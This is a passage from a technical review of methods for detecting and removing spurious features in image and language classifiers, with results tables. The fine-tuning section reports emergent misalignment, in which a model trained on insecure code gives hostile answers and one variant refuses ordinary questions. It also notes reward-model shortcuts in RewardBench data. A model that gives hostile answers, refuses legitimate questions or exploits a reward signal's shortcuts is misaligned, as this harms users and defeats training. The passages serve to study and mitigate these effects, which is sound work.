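The method starts from a plain grey image and adjusts its pixels to increase a component's α, which shows what the component responds to. It does this for the 128 components with the most variance and keeps the ten whose generated images the network most confidently assigns to the class. For each of the ten, a person looks at the generated image, the five training photographs with the highest α, and heatmaps for all six. They mark the component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the photographs consistently contain that thing, and the heatmaps fall mostly outside the object. For hummingbirds, one generated image shows a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder is clearly visible in 15% of the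 hummingbird training photographs, and another 15% show part of one.

This method works only with an adversarially robust network, one given extra training to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to pixels. With an ordinary network, the generated images are meaningless noise. One researcher went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and kept 322, in 233 classes.

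Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contain a spurious feature without the class object. Ordinary, non-robust classifiers labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. A model's score is the probability that it rates a genuine photograph of the class above one with only the spurious feature, averaged over the 100 classes. A model that ignores these features would score close to 1.

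The robust network scored 0.630. Ordinary models trained only on ImageNet did better, with 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.882 for VOLO-D5. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, raised its score to 0.910, possibly because some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders, are classes of their own there. The test included only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers got wrong, so the scores don't indicate how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

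Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, use single neurons instead of components. For each ImageNet class they take the five neurons that contribute most to the class score, and people judge whether each responds to the object or to something else. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, 630 were spurious, in 357 classes. They then rank a class's images by *spuriosity*, which is the average over its spurious neurons of

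(activation − class mean) / class standard deviation.

The ranking places otters in water at the top and otters on land at the bottom. The rankings provide a test set without new photographs. Across 89 models, accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the ten lowest-ranked images of each class than on the ten highest-ranked. This gap tended to be large for the same classes across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between any two models. Wang and colleagues conclude that training data influences these biases much more than the training method. If so, searching one model can reveal shortcuts that many others share.

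The gap was reversed in 15.7% of the classes. Accuracy on car wheels was 54.2% lower when the spurious feature, the body of a car, was prominent, because models tended to answer with one of ImageNet's car classes. Most of the spurious features (63.8%) were core features for some other class, so it is impractical to keep one list of bad features for a whole dataset.

The single-neuron method has a looser criterion, since a neuron can qualify without being able to trigger the class by itself, so its larger count of 630 doesn't mean it is more sensitive. Neuhaus and colleagues ran both methods on the same network and found that the top neurons for a class often responded to similar images. For hummingbirds, the top five neurons missed the feeder, which neural PCA found. Both methods can miss a feature if it falls outside the few neurons or components shown, or if a person doesn't recognise it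 in the images.

### Deleting an object and counting changed predictions

Deleting an object from images gives a numerical measure of how much a model relies on it, whereas heatmaps and pictures need interpretation. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, introduced SPIRE, a method for photographs in which annotators have outlined every object. To test whether a model uses people to detect tennis rackets, SPIRE takes the images that contain both, covers the people and counts how often the model changes its answer about the racket. The model changed its answer 63% of the time. It also found 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and only 41.2% in those without. A viewer looking at a heatmap for one of these photographs could have concluded that the person didn't matter, even though the model missed the racket once the person was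 covered.

Plumb and colleagues repeated the count for about 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO, a large annotated photograph collection. In 29 pairs, hiding the second object changed at least 40% of predictions about the first. Some of these pairs were obvious, such as forks and dining tables. In one negative pattern, the model had learned that a cat makes a necktie less likely. The user still has to decide which patterns are spurious.

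The method can test only objects that someone has outlined, so it misses lighting, blur and camera type. Plumb and colleagues partly relaxed this requirement in other experiments. For skin photographs, they used an automatic procedure to find the coloured stickers that appeared with one diagnosis.

Counterfactual image generators do not need a list of objects. They change an image slightly, while keeping it realistic, until the model's prediction flips. A person then checks whether the right answer has changed too. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with a classifier for smiling faces trained on photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. In one generated image, the mouth changes into a smile, so the prediction should change. In another, the mouth stays the same and the watermark gets bolder, which shows that the classifier is using the watermark. The share of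 flips that also change the right answer gives a rough measure of how far the model relies on the right features. This approach can find a feature that nobody had listed, if the generator can draw the change and a person can see it.

### Automated search in text

A short computer program can often detect a feature in text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this to automate the search for spurious features. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels, proposes patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. One rule for natural language inference, for instance, returns true if the hypothesis contains a negation word. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and the pipeline merges near-duplicates. It then tests whether each rule predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another. On the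 MNLI dataset, this reduced 625 proposals to ten.

The steps so far find only correlations in the data, so the pipeline next tests whether a trained model uses them. It first checks whether the model overpredicts the associated label on examples where the rule holds but that label is wrong. A language model then rewrites examples so that the rule no longer holds but the right answer stays the same. If the trained model's probability for the associated label falls by more than a small threshold, and the fall is statistically significant, the pipeline counts the feature as one the model uses.

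The table shows five of the ten rules. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the rule holds with the odds when it doesn't. The shift is the average change, in percentage points, in the label's probability after the rewrite. BERT and RoBERTa are language models that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on the task.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Examples of the label it covers | Shift | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
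|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is", "was", "are" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | Yes | No |
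| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. The largest shifts came from rules about shared words, which a hypothesis-only test cannot detect. The rule with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut. This case is weak evidence because the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect. The rule covers only 1% of contradictions, and its shift of 7.4 points is close to the one for negation.

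When several features occur in one text, the rewriting step usually removes them together, so the measured shift can overstate the effect of each. It also can't determine whether a feature is spurious. On film reviews, the pipeline found words such as "superb" that predicted the label, but the model used none of the 13 features tested on two datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. But a rewrite that keeps a review positive will probably replace "superb" with other praise, so the model could rely on words of praise in general and still pass the test. On a dataset of toxic comments, insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, but they are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. Most of the other features were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which are much better candidates for removal.

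Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a set of preference data for testing reward models. In its safety questions, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted one label, with an odds ratio of 161. Markdown headings predicted the label in the factual questions, and length predicted it in questions designed to have no single best answer. They had no reward model to test at this stage, so these are correlations that a reward model could exploit.

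### Features inside language models

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) look for spurious features inside a language model. A single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. They therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their method, SHIFT, estimates how much each feature affects a classifier's answer. A person then reads passages that activate the influential features and decides which features are irrelevant to the task.

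"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes a method in which a person inspects the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a classifier and picks out the spurious ones. In the main test, the classifier had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, and in the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A person could recognise the features for gendered words without any examples that broke the correlation, which is an advantage over methods that need labelled groups. However, the method can miss a feature that the autoencoder's dictionary leaves out or spreads over many entries, and a person can misjudge a feature from the passages shown for it.

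### When nobody suspects the feature

Many demonstrations of these methods use a shortcut that the researchers already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without that knowledge. They trained image classifiers on data with one of three planted signals (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background), each paired with a single class. They counted a classifier as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. For comparison, they also trained normal models, where the figure was below 10%.

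One study tested four kinds of heatmap, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to concepts the user names, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the spurious feature was a tag in the image, and the user knew about it and examined images that contained it, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. On hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on dog photographs, so a high score could be a false alarm. When the spurious feature was blur, the heatmaps and the concept method failed to detect it even when the user knew to look for it.

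To test the case where the signal is unknown, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from the two kinds of model on images without the signal. They concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed the shortcut. Some heatmaps differed considerably between the models, with similarities below 0.4, but that would be of little help to someone who has no normal model to compare with.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation, so explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. When participants were warned about possible spurious signals, only those who saw the concept method's explanations rejected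 it, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a spurious signal. A positive result would therefore show that the explanations contain useful information, but a person with only one model might still miss it. More recently, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label groups in small datasets with very strong spurious correlations, as might happen in medicine. SpRAy struggled when features were complex or groups were very unequal. The aeroplane padding shows that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. But a published discovery doesn't show how many other shortcuts the same search missed, and the controlled tests suggest that the number could be large.

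### Unused correlations and unnamed features

A correlation in the data does not reliably show what a model uses. Plumb and colleagues built training sets from 13 pairs of objects and varied how often the objects in each pair appeared together. For five pairs, even a nearly perfect correlation caused little or no loss of accuracy on balanced data. A model can also rely on an object that is not correlated with the one it is identifying. In COCO, people appear in 54% of photographs with toothbrushes and 54% of all photographs, yet hiding the person often changed the model's answer about the toothbrush. A search limited to strong correlations would have missed this pair.

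Testing the model avoids both mistakes, but the results apply only to the current model. A strong shortcut can keep a model from learning other features, so a correlation the model ignores now may become a shortcut after the next removal. A team that discarded that correlation as harmless may then have to find it again. RoBERTa ignored three features that BERT used when both were trained on the same data, so switching models can also change which features act as shortcuts.

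Features without a human name are harder still to find, because nearly every method here needs a name at some point. SPIRE needs an outlined object, the concept method needs examples of the concept, and UNMASK needs a rule that fits in a line of code. Neural PCA and sparse autoencoders can isolate a feature before anyone has named it, but a person then has to recognise it to judge whether it belongs to the task. A faint blur, a scanner's noise or a writing style spread over many small word choices can predict the answer and still be hard to recognise. UNMASK tried 95 candidate rules on the RewardBench 2 questions about following precise instructions, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the data may contain no superficial clue, or may contain one that their rules can't express.

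## How a known feature is removed

After finding a feature and judging it spurious, a team can change the training data, the loss, the activations inside the network or only the network's last layer. Nearly all these methods require the team to name the feature in advance, and most also require shortcut labels.

### Changing the data

The simplest way to remove a known feature is to delete it from the inputs, for instance by cropping a source tag out of a photograph. This works if nothing else in the input carries the same information, but in text something else usually does. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's professions from short online biographies. For each profession, they measured how much more often a classifier correctly identified women's profession than men's, and this gap rose with the share of women in the profession. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel,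 Elazar and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the gap and the share of women for one type of classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.71 after deleting every name and pronoun, presumably because other details of a biography also hint at gender.

Resampling changes how often the model trains on each example, but not the examples themselves. In the imaginary Waterbirds training set, using each of the 50 waterbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water 19 times as often gives the four groups equal weight. The background rule is then right 50% of the time instead of 95%, while the shape rule is still right 90% of the time, so standard training now favours shape. However, resampling adds no new images, and a large network can memorise the 50 in each of the smaller groups.

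A third option is to edit examples so that the feature varies while the answer stays the same, for example by pasting each bird onto both backgrounds. This adds examples of the rare combinations, but someone has to know what the edited input should look like. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that nobody knows this for most sensitive or spurious concepts. One of their examples is a classifier that judges the sentiment of tweets and picks up the author's gender. To edit that feature, someone would have to rewrite each tweet as a person of another gender would have written it.

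### Changing the loss

Ross and colleagues keep the data as it is and penalise the model for responding to the unwanted part. An annotator marks the irrelevant inputs in a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if input d (a pixel, say) should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss has three terms:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y_nk is 1 if k is the right class for example n and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to that class. The second term takes the gradient of the model's log probabilities with respect to each input, which measures how much a tiny change in that input would alter the prediction. It squares these gradients and adds them up wherever the mask is 1. The third term keeps the weights θ small.

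The main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a 4×4 grey swatch to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In training, the swatch's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 3 has a shade of 180 and a 7 has a shade of 80. In testing, the shades are random. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty applied to the swatches, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same level the network reaches on ordinary MNIST.

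The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose, because a model that uses the shortcut would also score well on validation data with the same swatches. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value outweighed the classification loss, and the model did no better than guessing. Not every example needs a mask. On their toy set of coloured images, masking about 5% of the examples was enough to switch the network to another rule, and 50 examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

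Penalizing the model's gradient on masked pixels can be preferable to deleting them, because people may draw the masks imprecisely and a penalty still lets the model use a wrongly masked pixel if it matters enough. But a mask only works for a feature with a location, so an annotator can outline a swatch but not a blur or a writing style. The gradient also describes only small changes to the input and can be close to zero where the model is very confident, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee that replacing the whole swatch would leave the answer unchanged.

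Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does not need a location. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group, which Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, write as

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[loss(model; x, y)], with x and y drawn from group g.

In the imaginary Waterbirds set, this objective prefers the shape rule to the background rule, even without resampling.

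Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it can protect only the groups on the list. It can also do little once a network fits all its training data, as the standard Waterbirds network did, because even the worst group then has almost no training loss left to reduce. The paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds used group DRO and has "the importance of regularization" in its subtitle. Regularization keeps a network from fitting its training data so closely.

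### Projecting out a direction

The next group of methods edits the network's activations. Let h be the list of activations for one input, and let p be the direction that a linear probe uses to detect the feature, scaled to length 1. The projection

h′ = h − (p·h)p

subtracts the part of h that lies along p. The probe's reading p·h′ is then zero for every input, so that probe can no longer detect the feature.

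Suppose a network describes each Waterbirds image with two numbers, h = (a, b). The first is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The second is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. A perfect background probe has p = (1, 0). For a waterbird on water:

- h = (1, 1)
- p·h = 1×1 + 0×1 = 1
- h′ = (1, 1) − 1×(1, 0) = (0, 1)

A waterbird on land starts at (−1, 1) and also ends at (0, 1), so the final classifier can no longer distinguish it from a waterbird on water. But b still carries information about the background. Of the 1,000 images with water backgrounds, 950 show waterbirds, so a new probe that uses only b can predict the background correctly 95% of the time.

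Whether that counts as failure depends on the goal, since a bird classifier is supposed to use b. Ravfogel and colleagues set a stricter goal, that no linear classifier should be able to predict the feature better than by guessing its most common value. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until a new probe does no better than that guess. In the example, the second probe would have the direction (0, 1), and removing it would leave every image at (0, 0), with no information about either the background or the bird.

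Real networks have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss is rarely that complete. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after all 35. Removing ten directions that people had chosen from pairs such as "he" and "she" lowered it only to 80.7%. After all 35 rounds of INLP, a small nonlinear network could still recover the association with 85.0% accuracy.

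Removing the feature lowered accuracy more when the feature and the answer were closely linked. In one test, the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, and the unwanted feature was whether the author wrote in African American English. When the dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, though the gap between dialects shrank from 0.45 to 0.15.

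The probe may also have the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can give weight to the core feature even when the spurious feature alone would let it classify perfectly. This happens if the core feature also separates the examples closest to the probe's boundary, because using both features then widens the margin. Suppose the background probe tilts to p = (0.8, 0.6), and a waterbird appears in front of an unusually large stretch of water, so that h = (3, 1). Then p·h is 3, and the projection gives (3, 1) − 3×(0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8). The bird coordinate has changed sign, so a classifier that reads only this coordinate was right before the projection but now misclassifies the bird as a landbird.

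In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the core features as the correlation grew stronger, until the classifier did no better than chance. Even when the original classifier did not use the unwanted concept at all, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy.

### Erasure in a single step

The repetition turns out to be largely unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), found that one projection along the difference between the two groups' average activations gave about as much protection against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining space less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), explain why averages are enough. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when the average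 activation is the same for every value of the feature. Their formula achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that varies with the feature, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. One comparison tested the removal of a word's part of speech, a feature with 18 categories, from BERT's activations. *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and still had not erased the feature completely.

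In the Waterbirds example, images with water have an average of (1, 0.9), because 95% of them show waterbirds, and images with land have an average of (−1, −0.9). To make these averages equal, the method has to remove the direction (1, 0.9), which has a large bird component. Apart from scale, this leaves only b − 0.9a, where a is the background value and b is the bird value.

| Group | Images | (a, b) | Left after removing only a | Left after equalising the averages |
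|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1.9 |
| Landbird on land | 950 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.1 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | (1, −1) | −1 | −1.9 |

In the last column, the average for images with water is (950×0.1 − 50×1.9)/1,000 = 0, and the average for images with land is also 0, so the erasure has met its goal. But anyone who knows that an image shows a waterbird can still tell the background from the number, since 0.1 means water and 1.9 means land. The common waterbirds and common landbirds are also now only 0.2 apart, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish.

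*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. If the feature and the answer are correlated, no method can hide the feature from linear classifiers both across the whole dataset and within each class while keeping a linear signal for the answer. The paper proposes a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences within each class. The fourth column of the table shows the result. Information about the bird stays intact, and the background can be predicted only through its correlation with the bird.

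The study is about privacy, but one of the features it tests is a known shortcut. Classifiers for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) can rely on the chest tubes used to treat it, and in the study's hospital data, 1,253 of the 1,423 X-rays with a tube also showed a pneumothorax. After standard LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though across all patients a classifier that saw only the activations detected tubes less accurately than a guess based only on the diagnosis. The LEACE variant recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers lost under standard LEACE, and it left tubes about as detectable within each diagnosis.

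### Separating features during training

Other methods discourage the network from mixing the two kinds of information in the first place. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the spurious feature from the network's activations, and the network learns to make it fail:

minimise loss(answer) − λ × loss(spurious feature)

Kumar and colleagues show that this method can fail in the same way as a probe. In their example, two different representations both reduce the second classifier to guessing and allow perfect accuracy on the task. Training produces the one with the wider margin, which still contains some of the unwanted feature.

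Disentanglement methods give each kind of information its own space. The network's output has two parts, z₁ for predicting the answer and z₂ for predicting the spurious feature, and the loss includes a penalty for any statistical dependence between them:

minimise loss(answer from z₁) + loss(spurious feature from z₂) + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

In practice, the classification losses are averaged. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares three choices of D with adversarial training and with rebalancing, which here means showing the rare groups more often. The tasks were to tell low digits from high ones, detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans. The spurious features were, respectively, stroke thickness, the patient's sex and an artificial noise pattern, each of which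 matched the answer in 95% of training images. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, as a percentage, on test images where the correlation was reversed.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96 | 72 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
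| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 97 | 77 | 93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that data and representation methods work best together. This is clearest for distance correlation, which measures whether images that are close together in z₁ are also close together in z₂. On the chest X-rays, however, distance correlation with rebalancing was no better than rebalancing alone, given a spread of four or five points between runs, and two other combinations were worse. Mutual information did well without rebalancing but took 501 minutes to train on the digits, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

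The result of He and colleagues suggests why rebalancing helps distance correlation so much. If the answer and the spurious feature are correlated in the training data, a z₁ that predicts one and a z₂ that predicts the other must also be correlated, so the penalty works against accuracy. Rebalancing removes this conflict by removing the correlation in the data. This does not explain why mutual information worked without rebalancing.

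Rebalancing changed which features the model used more than which features it represented. On the eye scans, a separate classifier could still detect the noise pattern from z₁ with 80% accuracy after rebalancing, compared with 84% after standard training and 55% after rebalancing with distance correlation. These models were small, with only four numbers in the final representation, and there was a single known spurious feature in each case.

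### Retraining the last layer

If a network already represents the core feature, changing how the last layer uses it may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. According to Hakemi and colleagues, the paper showed that networks from standard training learn core features but don't rely on them strongly. The method freezes everything except the last layer, a linear classifier, and retrains that layer on data where the groups are balanced.

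In the two-number example, the last layer computes a score w_a × a + w_b × b. On the original data, a large w_a adds little to the loss because the background usually matches the bird. On balanced data, the background doesn't help predict the bird, so the best value of w_a is zero. The activations still contain the background, but the classifier no longer uses it. The method needs group labels only for the balanced set, and it trains few weights. It can't help if the network never learned the core feature, which can happen when a stronger feature dominates early in training.

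The choice of data for retraining matters. On the biographies, *LEACE* reduced the gender gap across professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. The erasure had equalised the averages across all the biographies but not within each profession, so the refitted classifier could probably still detect gender there. Ravfogel and colleagues also refitted their last layer, and their gap after refitting was 0.095, down from 0.184 originally. They had trained each probe on people from a single profession, which is close to what He and colleagues recommend. However, they used up to 300 probes, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

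Hakemi and colleagues edit a single weight in a trained network. They treat the spurious feature as its own class, find the weight that contributes most to recognising it, and change that weight so the network can no longer recognise the feature. They also want the strength of the edit to be adjustable, because seagulls are usually near the sea and a model might reasonably rely on the background to some extent.

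### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning raises a different form of the problem, because removing a feature could damage useful knowledge the model already has. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on examples of insecure code and found that it also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The same code presented as teaching material did not have this effect. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, interpret emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation, because every training example combined the task of writing insecure code with the persona of a malicious programmer, and the model learned both.

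Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, projects the unwanted concept out of the model's activations during fine-tuning. Someone first has to identify the concept's direction, using either principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the original model may need that direction for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, leaves the feature in the model and blocks only new reliance on it:

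1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each ΔW. This consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, the top pair of singular vectors.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model. At every step, replace the gradient g with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ, where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern g contains.

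Suppose u and v are both (1, 0), so the pattern is the top-left entry of a 2×2 matrix. If the gradient has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), the method changes them to (0, 1) and (2, 3). Training can still change the other three entries. If the original model had a top-left weight of 7, it stays at 7. Projecting the direction out of the activations would instead stop the model from using that weight at all.

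No one has to label the feature, but the strongest pattern has to be the spurious one, and on a simple task it could be the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the pattern found will be close to the true spurious one if the spurious signal pushes the weights in the same direction on every example and is much stronger than the task signal. They also assume that the task signal is spread over many directions. If the average task signal is a fifth as strong as the spurious signal and spread evenly over 16 directions, their lower bound on the overlap between the pattern found and the true one is 1 − 2×0.2/√16 = 0.9 for a large dataset, where 1 is a perfect match.

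A 32-billion-parameter coding model answered eight general questions 100 times each. Task performance was measured by how often the model wrote vulnerable code when assigned to do so. The original model did this 39.9% of the time.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
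| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

These percentages exclude incoherent answers. With about 800 answers, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.4%, so GRASP's advantage over the better version of CAFT lies mainly in the task score. In the rows for the labelled direction, the problem seemed solved after one epoch, but most of it returned during the second as the model learned other directions for the same persona, so stopping early can give a misleading result.

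The second experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, while a CAFT-style method using the same kind of automatically found direction reduced them to 1.3%. The task score measured how closely the model's medical answers followed the instructions behind the training data, on a scale of 0 to 5. The CAFT-style method scored 2.85, while GRASP and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 2.28. Removing the direction only when the model was answering questions gave the lowest rate of misaligned answers, 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 general questions.

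For the third, they fine-tuned the same small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from posts that leaned politically right. On unrelated political topics, the model's score for right-leaning answers rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. The financial content of its answers scored 0.77 out of 5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the higher score as an improvement, but the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning. Training on this dataset made the model worse at giving financial advice, and GRASP only reduced the decline.

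## What a model relies on after one feature is removed

Researchers have tested most removal methods on data with one known spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds, but real data usually has several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested a wide range of methods on images with more than one spurious feature. Many of the methods reduced the errors caused by one feature but increased the errors caused by another.

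### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which each image shows a car, a background and a smaller object to the right of the car. The task is to classify the car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). The backgrounds and objects are also either urban (such as alleys and fireplugs) or country (such as forest roads and cows).

The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25%, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of all four kinds of image.

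A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.6% accuracy when Li and colleagues weighted the test images to match the training proportions. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower on images where only the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower where only the object was, and 69.2 points lower where both were. The network still classified most images correctly when only one cue was misleading, but just 28% when both were.

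### Labels for one shortcut or both

The next experiment tested four methods using shortcut labels for the background, the object or both. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group. Last-layer retraining retrains only the network's final layer. Domain-independent training uses a shared network with a separate classifier for each value of the shortcut. Subsampling discards training images until all groups are the same size. The last three columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues are unusual.

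| Method | Labels | Accuracy (%) | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
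| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
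| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

When given labels for only one shortcut, every method reduced the gap for that shortcut and widened the gap for the other. Group DRO with background labels cut the background gap to 4.2 points but raised the object gap to 26.9 points. With object labels, it raised the background gap to 31.4 points.

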